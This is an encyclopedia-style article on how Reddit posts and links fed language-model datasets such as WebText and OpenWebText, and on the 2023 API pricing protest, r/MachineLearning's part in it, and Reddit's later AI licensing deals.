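# r/MachineLearning, the 2023 Reddit API protest and the dispute over Reddit training data

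## How Reddit became a source of training text for language models

Reddit is a website where people post links and short texts, comment on them, and vote on what others have posted. In June 2023 thousands of its forums closed in protest at new charges for access to the site's data. Reddit defended the charges partly by arguing that AI companies had been using its posts for free. One of the site's forums, r/MachineLearning, had members on both sides of that question, since they wrote some of the posts and also built models from such text. The best-known early dataset drawn from Reddit, however, consisted of outside web pages that users had linked to. The users' own posts and comments circulated in a separate archive.

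### The site and its machine learning forum

Reddit is divided into forums called subreddits, whose names take the form r/Name. Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues (2020), in *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset*, counted 2,888,885 subreddits with posts between June 2005 and April 2019. A user starts a discussion with a submission, which is either a titled link or the user's own text, and others reply in comments. Volunteers called moderators run each subreddit. They set its rules, remove posts and can close it to the public. Baumgartner and colleagues note that these volunteers have substantial discretion, whereas Facebook and Twitter make such decisions centrally.

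Readers vote submissions and comments up or down. A post's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, though Reddit alters the number slightly to hinder spam programs. Posts with higher scores appear nearer the top. *Characterizing Abhorrent, Misinformative, and Mistargeted Content on YouTube*, a 2021 thesis that drew on Reddit data, explains that a user's karma summarises the scores of everything they have posted. Model builders apply the word more loosely to single posts, so their "3 karma" means a score of 3.

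Programs access Reddit through its application programming interface (API), which returns posts as structured data (author, time, score, text) instead of web pages. In early 2020, a single request returned at most 100 items. Phone apps and moderators' tools use the API, and people can also use it to copy the site in bulk.

r/MachineLearning is the subreddit for machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from data. Its moderators try to keep it to research and practice. In the description reproduced in The Hive Index's *22 Online Communities for ML Engineers*, they direct beginners to r/learnmachinelearning or r/mlquestions, talk of artificial general intelligence to r/singularity, and career questions to r/cscareerquestions. The Hive Index is a directory of online communities, and another of its pages, The Hive Index's *About r/MachineLearning*, lists the members the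 forum gained year by year. The entries up to 2023 add up to about 2.8 million. Of these, 1.3 million stand under 2023 alone, but the list has no entries for 2021 and 2022, so that figure probably covers all three years. A member is an account that has subscribed, which makes the total a measure of reach and a poor guide to how many people post.

The readership was wider than the description implies. AutoModerator, a program that posts on the moderators' behalf, opened a questions thread where one person asked where to sell spare computing time on graphics chips and another wanted to restore old family videotapes as a present. Specialists also used the forum. In a post on an undated front page of *r/MachineLearning*, a user warned that spam had replaced the text on Papers with Code, a site that tracks research results, and shared archived copies of the dataset pages they had managed to save.

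### WebText: other people's pages, chosen by vote

OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, presented the language model GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The model had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The technical paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), explains why the choice of text mattered. The team wanted a model that learned tasks without anyone training it on them, so it needed varied writing in which people happen to perform those tasks. For example, one page in the dataset quotes a Canadian politician's remark in French and then gives the English translation. A model has to learn a little translation to predict such passages well.

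Radford and colleagues used Reddit votes to choose web pages for their training text. The obvious alternative was Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages many times larger than the datasets then in use, but much of it was unintelligible, and paying people to sort it would have been exceptionally expensive.

OpenAI collected the outbound links on Reddit that had received at least 3 karma, about 45 million in all, and left out links created after December 2017 for the version that trained GPT-2. The programs Dragnet and Newspaper then extracted the readable text from each page's code. OpenAI removed duplicates and applied further cleaning rules, which it did not publish. According to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, written by people who later rebuilt the dataset, this cleaning removed pages in languages other than English. OpenAI also removed every Wikipedia article, because many tests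 of language models draw on Wikipedia and training on the test text would inflate a model's score. The resulting collection, named WebText, contained slightly over 8 million documents.

WebText therefore consisted of news stories, blog posts and other pages written mostly by people with no connection to Reddit. It did not include the comments beneath the links. Reddit's users contributed their votes on the links, which they had cast for their own purposes and at no cost to OpenAI. Radford and colleagues called the score threshold a heuristic indicator that other users found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny". The threshold was low, since a new post starts with a score of 1 and needed only two net upvotes from other users to reach it.

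GPT-2 beat the best earlier results on seven of eight language modelling tests without training specific to them. This result does not show how much the Reddit filter contributed, because the largest GPT-2 was also more than ten times the size of its predecessor.

OpenAI then enlarged the dataset using the same method. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) describes WebText2, which added links from January to October 2018, again with a minimum of 3 karma. It contained 20.3 million documents and 22.9 billion tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. WebText2 became one of five datasets used to train GPT-3, the much larger model that OpenAI presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The figures below come from that paper, except for the third column, which is calculated from the second.

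| Dataset | Tokens (billions) | Share of available tokens | Weight in the training mix | Passes during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (filtered) | 410 | 82.2% | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 | 3.8% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 | 2.4% | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 | 11.0% | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 | 0.6% | 3% | 3.4 |

WebText2 supplied 19 billion of the 499 billion tokens in GPT-3's training datasets, just under 4%, but 22% of the examples used in training. OpenAI deliberately did not sample the datasets in proportion to their size. Training ran for 300 billion tokens in total, which covered WebText2 almost three times and less than half of the filtered Common Crawl. A given passage in WebText2 was therefore used between six and seven times as often as a given passage in Common Crawl. OpenAI accepted a small risk that the model would learn repeated passages too closely, in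 exchange for text it considered better.

The table's count of 19 billion tokens for WebText2 does not fit its other figures. If 22% of the 300 billion training tokens came from a dataset of that size, the model would have passed through it about 3.5 times, not 2.9. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* gives a count of 22.9 billion, which matches the 2.9 passes and is probably right. On that count, WebText2 made up about 4.6% of the available text but 22% of the training tokens, a gap almost as wide as the one in the table.

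### OpenWebText and the Pushshift archive

OpenAI released only 250,000 documents from WebText, all from the portion reserved for testing, so anyone who wanted the rest had to rebuild it. On the release page, OpenAI gave an address where writers could ask to have their work removed.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, then master's students at Brown University, recreated OpenAI's WebText dataset in 2019 and named the result OpenWebText. According to *OpenGPT-2*, their account of the work, they took the Reddit links from Pushshift, an independent archive of the site, and applied a vote threshold close to OpenAI's. They removed Wikipedia, videos, PDFs and other files unlikely to yield usable text, but could not determine whether their filters matched OpenAI's. To remove near-copies, they broke each document into overlapping runs of five units and discarded documents that shared too many of these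 with another. They also discarded documents shorter than 128 tokens. The final dataset had 8,013,769 documents, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, and was very close in size to WebText.

The contents were less similar. In *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a study of why language models produce abusive text, researchers searched both collections for near-identical documents and found an overlap of about 29%. That figure is a lower bound, and the two teams had gathered links from different periods. Still, OpenWebText is better understood as a second collection built by the same method than as a copy.

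The dataset was still widely used. Facebook used it to train the language model RoBERTa. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that people downloaded it about 1.2 million times in February 2023 from Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, where it was the most popular of some 20,000 public datasets. Four months before the protest, people experimenting with language models were commonly using a dataset selected by Reddit's votes.

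All this depended on Pushshift. Jason Baumgartner, who ran it, compiled a first bulk release of about 1.65 billion Reddit comments in 2015 (The Next Web, 2015). According to the release's description at the Internet Archive, this took 14 months of work and "a lot of API calls". The archive that Baumgartner and colleagues described in 2020 held 651,778,198 submissions and 5,601,331,385 comments, from June 2005 to April 2019. Pushshift offered these as monthly files that anyone could download. It also ran an API that handled 500 million requests a month, with full-text search and a limit of 500 items per request, five times Reddit's. More than 100 peer-reviewed papers had used the data by late 2019.

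WebText contains outside pages without the Reddit discussion of them, while Pushshift archived the discussion itself. For every comment, the archive stored the full text, the author's account name, the time, the subreddit, the score and the identifier of the post or comment that it answered. That identifier lets researchers and model builders reassemble whole conversations in order. The archive also preserved material that Reddit had taken down. *RealToxicityPrompts* notes that posts from banned subreddits were available only in such copies. Reddit could not recall the files once people had them. It cut off Pushshift's access in 2023, but *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) still used Pushshift records for 2005 to 2009, obtained through the file-sharing service Academic Torrents.

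Model builders could also combine the two kinds of data. In *Zero-shot Text Classification With Generative Language Models*, Puri and Catanzaro (2019) started from a separate reconstruction of WebText, also named OpenWebText, and attached to each page the titles Reddit users had given it when they posted it. They then trained GPT-2 on these titles by having it pick the right one for a page from a list of up to 15. The model learned to sort text into categories it had not trained on, and did best with encyclopedia entries, where it beat random guessing by 45 percentage points.

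### Which subreddits the links came from

Puri and Catanzaro found links from about 50,700 subreddits in their version of OpenWebText, but the links were very unevenly spread. r/politics had the most, with 245,308, followed by r/worldnews with 122,884 and r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, with 80,042. About half of the fifteen most frequent subreddits were political. The two researchers suggest that filtering for reputable outside links favours forums where people post news.

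WebText came without a record of where each link had appeared, but *RealToxicityPrompts* traced some of its documents to subreddits by looking up OpenWebText's links in Pushshift and matching the documents to WebText. It found that GPT-2 had trained on at least 40,000 documents shared in r/The_Donald, which Reddit had by then placed under restrictions, and 4,000 from r/WhiteRights, which Reddit had banned. Although OpenAI had used a blocklist of offensive subreddits, an automated classifier rated 4.3% of WebText documents as toxic, twice the rate in OpenWebText. Such classifiers are crude and tend to wrongly flag text in African American English. The paper's broader objection, which does not depend on the classifier, is that Reddit's users skew male, so choosing documents by Reddit votes determines whose language a model learns.

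Some links shared in r/MachineLearning very likely entered WebText by the same route, though this is an inference. Going by yearly figures from The Hive Index, the forum had about 177,000 members at the end of 2017, when link collection for GPT-2 stopped. A forum of that size could easily give a link to a research blog the few votes it needed. No published breakdown gives a number for the forum, but it is not among the top fifteen subreddits in Puri and Catanzaro. r/Libertarian was fifteenth with 23,711 links, so r/MachineLearning contributed at most about that many to their dataset.

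The research group EleutherAI later built OpenWebText2, a reconstruction of WebText, from Reddit submissions up to April 2020 for the Pile, a large public training set, according to EleutherAI's *OpenWebText2*. EleutherAI saved the list of subreddits in which each link had appeared, according to OpenWebText2's *Dataset Replication*, so the dataset could have shown how many links came from each subreddit. Hugging Face's *OpenWebText2* page now marks the dataset as defunct because the source data is no longer available.

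There is firmer, though still slight, evidence that people in the forum were thinking about how to build such models. In a 2019 *Ask HN* post on the programmers' site Hacker News, the user sharemywin set out what a copy of GPT-2 would require, beginning with 8 million articles located through Pushshift's Reddit files. Someone replied by passing on a cost estimate, with a link to an r/MachineLearning thread, of about $43,000 for 32 of Google's specialised AI processors running for a week at $8 an hour each. That thread would not have been in WebText, which held no Reddit discussions, but Pushshift collected the comments of every public subreddit, including r/MachineLearning.

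## Reddit's 2023 API charges and the case it made from AI training

Until 2023, developers could copy Reddit's content through its API for free, whether they were building a moderator's tool, a phone app or a language model. On 18 April 2023 Reddit announced that this would end. Over the next weeks it banned developers from training AI models on users' posts without permission and set a price for heavy use of the API. The ban concerned AI companies, while the price fell mainly on small developers whose apps let people read Reddit, though people often discussed the two changes as one.

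### The April terms

Reddit would open a "premium access point" for anyone who needed higher usage limits or broader rights to the content, according to Gordon (2023) in *Reddit will charge companies and organizations to access its data*. The company named no price and gave 19 June as the starting date. Commercial uses such as training language models would need a separate agreement with Reddit, according to The Verge's *Reddit’s upcoming API changes will make AI companies pony up*. Researchers and people who built moderation tools would keep free access.

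The earlier API terms had not mentioned machine learning. The Decoder quoted the new clause, which prohibited using posts to train "a machine learning or AI model without the express permission of rightsholders". It is unclear who the rightsholders are. *With its API Update, Reddit Should Start Paying its Users* (Youssuff, 2023) quoted the site's user agreement, under which users grant Reddit a permanent, non-exclusive licence that it can pass on to others. A non-exclusive licence normally leaves the writer's rights intact, so read literally, the clause would require an AI company to ask the people who wrote the posts. But in the accompanying FAQ, Reddit told developers to get permission from the company.

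The clause also covered only what users had written on Reddit. A dataset of outside pages linked from Reddit, such as WebText, would contain almost none of that writing, but a company collecting the links through the API would still have needed a commercial agreement.

Steve Huffman, Reddit's co-founder and chief executive, explained the change to The New York Times by arguing that Reddit's conversations were valuable and that the company did not need to give that value to "some of the largest companies in the world for free". He objected to firms that crawled the site, made money from it and returned nothing to Reddit's users. Isaac added in *Money talks*, the syndicated text of the newspaper's article, that AI companies could use the posts to build automated substitutes for Reddit. Reddit was also preparing to sell shares to the public.

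Supporters of this argument included Nathan Lambert, who worked at Hugging Face and called charging for the data "a smart business move" in Marketplace's *Reddit to start charging AI companies for data* (2023). Even some moderators who later closed their forums accepted part of it. Reddit had said it owed its communities responsible stewardship of their posts, and the moderators of r/TechSupport wrote in *Blackout* that they "could not agree more".

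### Pushshift loses its access

Soon after the announcement, Reddit cut off Pushshift, which had supplied researchers and model builders with Reddit data. Reddit told moderators that Pushshift had broken the API terms and had not responded to repeated attempts to contact it.

Privacy was one of the stated reasons. Joseph Reagle's *On TheoryOfReddit* describes how Pushshift kept posts after users had deleted them, required those users to request removal separately and then fell behind on the requests. Some people used the archive specifically to find deleted messages. The privacy complaint was reasonable whether or not anyone trained a model on the files.

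For researchers, the free access Huffman had promised was a poor replacement for Pushshift. Baumgartner and colleagues had noted that Pushshift could return summary statistics across the whole site, which Reddit's own API could not do. A later audit, NetLab UFRJ's *Reddit*, requested every post containing the word "brexit" from the API and received only a subset. Brian Keegan, a co-author of the 2020 Pushshift paper, published an open letter about the restrictions. On 9 June Huffman said Reddit was working with Pushshift to restore access for verified moderators, but he did not mention researchers.

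Some researchers found another source. *Reddit Rehab* (Waltenberger, Voggenreiter and colleagues, 2025), a study of people who had used third-party apps, analysed 5.4 million comments from January to November 2023. The comments came from Arctic Shift, a separate archive built through Reddit's official API, so someone was still copying Reddit in bulk through the API months after the charges began.

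### The tariff and the Apollo calculation

Reddit published its API prices on 9 June, in the post that opened Huffman's question session with users. LvxferreM, a user of the Reddit-like forum network Lemmy, preserved a copy. From 1 July, a program could make 100 API requests a minute for free if it identified itself through OAuth, a standard sign-in system, and 10 a minute if it did not. Use above those limits would cost $0.24 per 1,000 requests.

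Reddit had told app developers the price earlier. On 31 May it quoted the same rate, $12,000 for 50 million requests, to Christian Selig, the sole developer of the iPhone app Apollo. MacRumors' *Popular Reddit App Apollo Would Need to Pay $20 Million Per Year* (2023) reported that Apollo had made 7 billion requests the month before. At that rate, 7 billion requests a month would cost $1.68 million a month, or about $20 million a year.

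The free allowance of 100 queries a minute was far too small for an app of this size. Apollo's seven billion requests a month came to about 162,000 a minute, some 1,600 times the limit. Its average user made 344 requests a day, so the allowance would have served about 420 users, and only if their requests were spread evenly around the clock.

At 344 requests a day, each user would have cost Selig about $2.50 a month. Reddit's post put the cost for a typical app at less than $1, which implies fewer than about 140 requests a day. Reddit employees had publicly called Apollo's use of the API excessive, so part of the dispute was about efficiency. But making fewer requests would not have been enough to bring Apollo's costs within its subscription revenue. Platformer's *Reddit goes dark* reported that Apollo had about 50,000 paying subscribers. At the current price of $1.50 a month, they would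 bring in roughly $900,000 a year before Apple took its share.

In the emails between Selig and Huffman (2023), which Selig published, he offered to raise his prices and drop most non-paying users, cutting Apollo's requests by about 86%. In return he asked for half the rate, $0.12 per 1,000 calls, and three months to make the change. He had already sold yearly subscriptions for $10, which left him 58 cents a month per subscriber after Apple's cut. A Reddit employee replied that the rates were standard and there were "no negotiated discounts". Billing would start on 1 July, with the first payment due at the end of August.

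On 8 June Selig announced that Apollo would close. Two other popular apps, Reddit is Fun and Sync, also decided to shut down. By then Selig and Reddit were also arguing about a phone call in which he had suggested, calling it mostly a joke, that if Apollo really cost Reddit $20 million a year, the company could pay him $10 million and have the app "quiet down". According to CJR's *Reddit goes to war with its volunteer moderators* (2023), Huffman accused him of blackmail. In the transcript Selig published, the Reddit employee on the call first says the remark sounds like a threat, then accepts that it referred to Apollo's heavy API use and apologises.

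Huffman took questions from Reddit users the next day. In his opening post, he promised free access for moderation tools and for non-commercial apps that helped disabled people use the site, and admitted that the timetable was tight, but he did not lower the price. When a user asked about Reddit's growing focus on profit, he answered that the company would stay "profit-driven until profits arrive". A reporter for The Verge, quoted by CJR, saw "seemingly universal anger" in the replies.

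### How far AI explains the price

The opening post of 9 June did not mention AI. It said Reddit could "no longer subsidize commercial entities that require large-scale data use", which applies equally to AI companies and reading apps. On 1 June, Selig had asked Huffman whether the pricing was meant to curb AI training, but the replies he published do not answer the question.

A price per call is also a poor way to charge for training data, because a company building a dataset needs each comment only once. Another Lemmy user, blakerboy777, pointed out that a reading app fetches the same popular posts several times a day for every user.

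The size of the difference depends on how many items one call can return. An undated copy of Reddit's API documentation gives a maximum of 100 posts per list and 100 comments per request for more of a thread. The limit was the same in early 2020, so it probably applied in 2023 too. The table illustrates what the published rate would have meant and does not record what any AI company paid. The totals for the whole site, 1 billion posts and 16 billion comments by the end of 2023, come from BNN Bloomberg (2024).

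| Use of the API | Calls | Cost at $0.24 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo for one year | 84 billion | $20.2 million |
| 1 billion comments, 100 per call | 10 million | $2,400 |
| 1 billion comments, 10 per call | 100 million | $24,000 |
| All 17 billion posts and comments, 100 per call | 170 million | $40,800 |
| All 17 billion posts and comments, 10 per call | 1.7 billion | $408,000 |

A real collector would get fewer than 100 comments per call, because many threads have only a few comments and some of the site's older content is hard to retrieve through the API. Even at 10 per call, collecting the entire site would have cost about a fiftieth of Apollo's annual bill. A patient collector might have avoided paying altogether. At 100 calls a minute and 100 comments per call, a single program could fetch 14.4 million comments a day for free, compared with the roughly 5 million a day that Reddit's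 users were writing in April 2019.

Under the April terms, an AI company could not train on posts collected through the API without permission, however few calls it made, and it would have to negotiate a separate price for that permission. Reddit could have kept this rule and charged reading apps much less. Charging all heavy users would not have added much protection against collectors posing as apps, because the free allowance was already large enough for bulk copying.

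Reddit's other reasons explain the price better. The first was hosting, and Huffman put the "pure infrastructure costs" of supporting third-party apps at about $10 million a year (Grantham-Philips, 2023, *Reddit CEO defiant as moderator strike shutters thousands of forums*). He had said "tens of millions of dollars" in the question session. If the lower figure is right, Apollo alone would have owed twice what all the apps together cost Reddit to serve, so Reddit did not need a rate that high to cover its costs.

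The rest of the price probably reflects lost business. Third-party apps did not show Reddit's advertisements, so their users earned money for the developers and none for Reddit. Gordon reported that as early as April, one developer said company staff had cited "the opportunity costs of users not using the official app". Selig's emails also mention Reddit saying it had based the price on opportunity cost, the income it gave up when people read the site elsewhere. This is an ordinary reason to charge a competitor, but it has little to do with language models.

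Reddit also argued that the charges would affect very few developers. Huffman wrote in his post that over 90% of apps could stay on the free tier, and on 15 June the company raised this figure to 98%, provided the apps made no money and stayed under the limit. Each app counts equally in this percentage, so a bot with one user counts as much as Apollo. Huffman gave a more informative figure to Michigan Public (2023), saying that 97% of users did not read Reddit through any third-party app. The remaining 3% were still a lot of people on a site with some 57 million daily visitors.

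### Scraping, and the people who wrote the posts

Critics doubted that API rules could keep Reddit's text out of training sets. Most of the site was open to anyone with a web browser, so programs could read it too. The Decoder noted that more than a decade of Reddit data was already in Common Crawl. Kevin Gosschalk of Arkose Labs, a fraud-prevention firm that sells protection against bots, said in Tech Monitor that scraping bots were "circumventing API fees completely". He had a commercial interest in saying this, but the technical point is sound.

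The user agreement forbade scraping without Reddit's written consent, but to enforce this, Reddit would have to detect the scraper and then block it or sue. The API rules were more useful for new material than for old material, which companies already had. An AI company that wanted a steady supply of new, well-organised conversations without a legal dispute had a reason to sign an agreement with Reddit.

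The objection about payment was harder for Reddit to answer. Huffman had complained that AI companies returned no value to Reddit's users, but under the new terms the money would go to Reddit. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst quoted by CJR, said that Huffman and his team "didn't create that data" and that users had, supervised by unpaid moderators. Youssuff cited Northwestern University research that valued the moderators' work at at least $3.4 million a year.

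Youssuff accepted that the user agreement gave Reddit the legal right to sell access. He objected that people had agreed to it before anyone expected their comments to train commercial chatbots, and that Reddit had offered them neither a share of the income nor a way to refuse. He proposed a setting that would let users exclude their posts from language models, a requirement that AI companies remove posts that users later deleted, and payments to those who took part. The April terms included neither the setting nor the payments.

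## r/MachineLearning and the June 2023 blackout

The April terms gave Reddit's users no say in the sale of their posts, but moderators could still close the forums containing those posts, and on 12 June 2023 thousands did. r/MachineLearning appears to have been one of the closed forums. The notice associated with it gave Reddit's treatment of third-party apps as the reason and did not mention AI.

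### The site-wide protest

The organisers worked mainly through r/ModCoord, a subreddit where moderators coordinate. They planned to close their forums for 48 hours and wanted Reddit to pause the API changes. Their main complaint was the price of API access. According to Fortune (2023), they also objected to Reddit's plan to limit adult content in third-party apps, and to an official app that was still not accessible to blind and visually impaired users. Many moderators feared losing the tools they used to keep out spam.

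Business Insider reported that a list on Reddit named 7,266 subreddits planning to take part, with more than 28,000 moderators between them. By 10:15 a.m. Eastern time on 12 June, nearly 7,200 subreddits had closed, according to Morris (2023) in *Your favorite subreddit is probably dark*. These were a tiny fraction of all subreddits, but several had more than 30 million members each. Much of the site stopped loading that day, and SiliconANGLE's *Reddit users come together in protest after highly unpopular API changes* (2023) attributed the crash to the blackout.

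Many forums stayed closed after the 48 hours ended. Fortune (2023) reported on 16 June that Huffman said they were "not going to stay offline indefinitely", even if Reddit had to find new moderators. The organisers were still asking for a pause. Reddit also threatened to replace moderators who reopened their forums for reading but barred new posts, according to Engadget's *Reddit takes control of popular subreddit that protested API changes*.

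Some moderators, including those of r/formula1 and r/videos, protested without closing their forums by labelling them "not safe for work", which stopped Reddit from showing ads there (Platformer's *What we're learning from the Reddit blackout* describes the tactic). Reddit removed some of the moderators who resisted. In July it took over r/malefashionadvice, which had 5.4 million members and whose moderators had been directing people to the chat service Discord.

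The protest did not change the price. Apollo, Sync and Reddit is Fun shut down on 30 June, while a few other apps survived by charging subscriptions. Reddit exempted some non-commercial apps for disabled users, as Huffman had promised before the blackout began.

The forums reopened slowly. According to Slashdot's *Thousands of Subreddits Remain Dark as Reddit Protests Approach Third Week*, 2,503 were still closed around 25 June, about a third of the number on the first morning. More than 2,000 remained closed in July, after the apps had shut down, according to Slashdot's *One of Reddit's Biggest Communities Is Suggesting Users Move To Discord*. By early August the technology site Gizmodo had concluded that the protest was over and Reddit had won. r/aww, r/pics and r/videos, three of the largest forums to hold out, had reopened weeks earlier under joke rules that their members voted for.

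### What r/MachineLearning did

The best evidence that r/MachineLearning closed is a comment in *r/Haskell is going dark*, a thread on a discussion site for the programming language Haskell. Among the subreddits they visited, the commenter listed r/machinelearning, r/math, r/linux and r/java as closed, and r/rust and r/kotlin as open. The comment is undated, but the thread had begun by 22 June, when *A weekly overview of the most popular Haskell news, articles and packages* (2023) linked to it.

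The description of *Machine Learning*, an automated archive of r/MachineLearning on Lemmy, says "This subreddit is temporarily closed in protest of Reddit killing third party apps" and refers readers to r/ModCoord and r/Save3rdPartyApps. The program that runs the archive probably copied this text from the subreddit.

The moderators used a standard notice. TechPowerUp found the same text on r/hardware, where visitors saw it because the forum had gone private. r/MachineLearning had therefore probably gone private too, since a forum that only barred new posts would have remained readable. The standard wording is weak evidence of what r/MachineLearning's moderators thought about AI companies using Reddit's data. The moderators of r/TechSupport, however, addressed that issue in a notice they wrote themselves.

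The protest may have lasted into August. *Machine Learning*, a proposal for a new community on the question-and-answer site Codidact, describes the subreddit as "(at the time of writing) protesting against what Reddit is doing". The proposal is undated, but its first version linked to another proposal, *AI Tech*, so it must be the later of the two. *AI Tech* probably appeared only a few days before 2 August 2023, the date of its earliest expressions of interest, since people usually respond to such proposals soon after they appear.

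If that dating is right, the writer believed that r/MachineLearning was still protesting about seven weeks after the blackout began. This is plausible because more than 2,000 subreddits were still closed in July. But one sentence in a proposal for a rival site is not enough to establish a two-month closure, since the writer may have relied on an old notice. The Lemmy archive shows the closure notice above r/MachineLearning posts from February 2025, when the forum was clearly open. The notice would have been just as misleading on Reddit if a moderator had reopened the forum without editing its description.

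These sources do not establish exactly when the forum closed and reopened, who made the decision, whether members voted on it, or what members thought of the protest or of charging AI companies.

*Reddit blackout announcements* (2024) is a larger collection of moderators' announcements, taken from the posts they pinned to the top of their forums. Its compiler took the names of 5,351 subreddits from three lists of participants on r/ModCoord, then used Reddit's API to save whatever each had pinned on 11 and 12 June. The listed subreddits intended to take part but did not necessarily close. Many had pinned nothing, and many of the saved posts were unrelated to the protest. The dataset covers only about three quarters of the 7,266 subreddits that eventually signed up, so a forum missing from it may still have joined.

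The compiler, one of the researchers worried about access to Reddit's data, wrote that the new charges had made this kind of collection unfeasible without outside funding. That seems too pessimistic for a project of this size. The free allowance of 100 requests a minute would cover all 5,351 subreddits in under an hour at one request each, or in a few hours at several requests each.

### The argument over closing a forum

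The person who listed r/machinelearning as closed was unhappy that r/haskell had closed. They found it ironic that moderators complained about changes imposed on them and then made a forum private without everyone's consent. They also worried that a technical community would scatter across several sites, each requiring its own account. Someone in the thread argued that Reddit was a company and could charge what it liked, and that people who disagreed could leave without closing the forum to everyone else.

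Others defended the decision. One wrote that r/haskell had discussed the blackout beforehand with very little dissent, and that the top comment in favour had received 138 upvotes. The objector, who said they visited a couple of times a week and had missed the discussion, replied that such votes favour people who visit every day.

A different participant objected that users had written their posts for other Reddit users to read, and that the moderators had hidden them without asking or giving users time to save copies. Another could no longer see their own comments. Critics had made a similar complaint about Reddit's plan to sell users' posts for AI training, which also let someone else decide what happened to users' writing. As a compromise, participants proposed making r/haskell readable again but closed to new posts, and one reported that a member named Taylor had already agreed.

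Going private would have caused the same problem at r/MachineLearning, cutting off people who used its old discussions of papers and methods, including those who had never heard of Apollo. It would have done much less to hinder companies that wanted the text for training, because copies of older posts were already circulating in the Pushshift files.

### Who left Reddit

Waltenberger and colleagues studied users of six third-party apps. Reddit's data does not show which app someone used, so the researchers followed the site-wide activity of 9,125 people who had posted in the apps' own subreddits between January and November 2023. The table compares daily averages for the four months before the protest and the four months after the shutdown, leaving out June and July.

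| Daily average | February to May | August to November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active app users in the sample | 3,263 | 2,548 | −22% |
| Comments by these users | 17,404 | 14,610 | −16% |
| Active users who had threatened to leave | 75 | 41 | −45% |
| Active users in ten popular subreddits | 127,200 | 126,725 | −0.4% |

The shutdown clearly drove some people away. On 30 June alone, 331 people in the sample made their last comment, compared with about six a day over the previous six months. The researchers conclude that 22% of app users left permanently, but their figures do not quite establish this. The average number of people active each day also falls when people stay but post less often. Some people would have left anyway, since six a day is about 2% of the sample every month. On the other hand, the sample includes people who posted in an app's subreddit after the shutdown, and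 so had not left when it happened, which pushes the estimate down.

The paper's conclusion that the shutdown had no discernible effect on Reddit as a whole is based on the last row of the table. The ten subreddits were those most popular with the app users, including r/askreddit, r/politics and r/nba. Their numbers varied so much from day to day that the comparison could easily have missed a fall of about 2%. This matters because, according to the paper, losing even one or two per cent of users could prompt others to follow. Still, no wave of departures had appeared by November, and a large loss would have been visible.

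The researchers estimate that Reddit gained $16 million to $18 million a year in advertising revenue from app users who stayed, assuming these users were worth as much to advertisers as the average user. This fits the earlier evidence that Reddit set its price partly to recover business from the apps. They also suggest that moderators' grievances drove the protest more than users' did, and that many users may not have supported it. The data cannot show whether users supported the blackout, since a person could support it and then keep using Reddit.

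r/MachineLearning was not among the ten subreddits, and most of its readers had probably never posted in an app's forum. The study therefore gives no indication of how many people it lost.

### Lemmy and other destinations

Lemmy, a network of separately run forums that resembles Reddit, was one of the main alternatives. Its active users rose from 1,385 in June 2023 to about 68,947 in July, according to figures that Waltenberger and colleagues took from a site that tracks such networks. The number then fell to around 32,000 before starting to grow again. Even at the peak, Lemmy had only about one active user for every 1,060 of Reddit's daily users, who numbered 73 million according to the paper. The figures do not show which subreddits the newcomers had used.

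Some moderators tried to move their whole communities off Reddit. In mid-June, quippd (2023) published a list of replacement sites that moderators had set up or endorsed. For instance, the moderators of r/Blind had started a Lemmy site, and those of r/jellyfin, a forum for media-server software, had closed it and opened their own forum. r/MachineLearning is not on the list.

Lemmy already had a machine learning community before the protest. A later copy of its page, *Machine Learning*, shows 1,765 readers, while the subreddit had about 2.8 million members by the end of 2023. One participant in the Lemmy community started a weekly thread about what people were reading, to "replicate a similar tradition from R/machinelearning and to trigger engagement". The automated archive of r/MachineLearning, which let people follow the subreddit from Lemmy, had 17 readers.

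The Codidact proposal was another attempt to set up a machine learning community elsewhere. Its author wanted a technical forum and complained that the community was already split between two question-and-answer sites, Cross Validated and Data Science. The author mentioned the protest at r/MachineLearning only in passing. In a later comment, the apparent author, a user called mr Tsjolder, admitted that the proposal had "not gained much traction yet".

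## Licensing deals, lawsuits and the closing of public access, 2024 to 2026

The protest did not change the API price, and eight months later Reddit announced that Google had bought a licence to its posts. OpenAI followed in May 2024. Reddit then sued companies it accused of taking posts without paying, and in autumn 2026 it began to close the free ways for programs to read the site.

### The Google and OpenAI licences

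Reddit announced its agreement with Google on 22 February 2024. Google got a continuous supply of posts through the API and could use them to train its models and to show Reddit discussions in its products. Reddit got money and the use of Vertex AI, Google's service for building AI applications, to improve its search. The OpenAI agreement of 16 May gave ChatGPT the same kind of live access. In return, OpenAI became an advertising partner and agreed to supply models for new features for Reddit's users and moderators.

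Neither company published a price. Fischer (2026), in *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*, gives the reported figure for Google as $60 million a year, about three times what Apollo would have owed under the 2023 price list. Reddit's IPO filing gives only a combined value of $203 million over two to three years for the licensing contracts signed in January 2024. Reddit expected to record at least $66.4 million of this as revenue in 2024. If the press reports are right, Google accounted for most of that 2024 revenue.

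Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had an interest on both sides of the second deal. He had sat on Reddit's board until 2022 and held nearly 9% of its shares before it went public. OpenAI disclosed that he was a shareholder and said that its chief operating officer had led the negotiations and its independent directors had approved the deal.

Reddit's shares began trading in March 2024. The company reports licensing under "other revenue", which covers everything except advertising, so that figure is an upper limit on its licensing revenue. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from Rijo's *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (2026) and eMarketer's *Reddit posts 64% ad revenue jump, but Google dispute clouds outlook*. The percentage shares and other revenue for 2025 are calculated from them.

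| Quarter | Total revenue | Advertising | Other revenue | Other as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | 585 | 549 | 36 | 6.1% |
| April to June 2026 | 805 | 762 | 43 | 5.3% |
| July to September 2026 | 895 | 847 | 48 | 5.4% |

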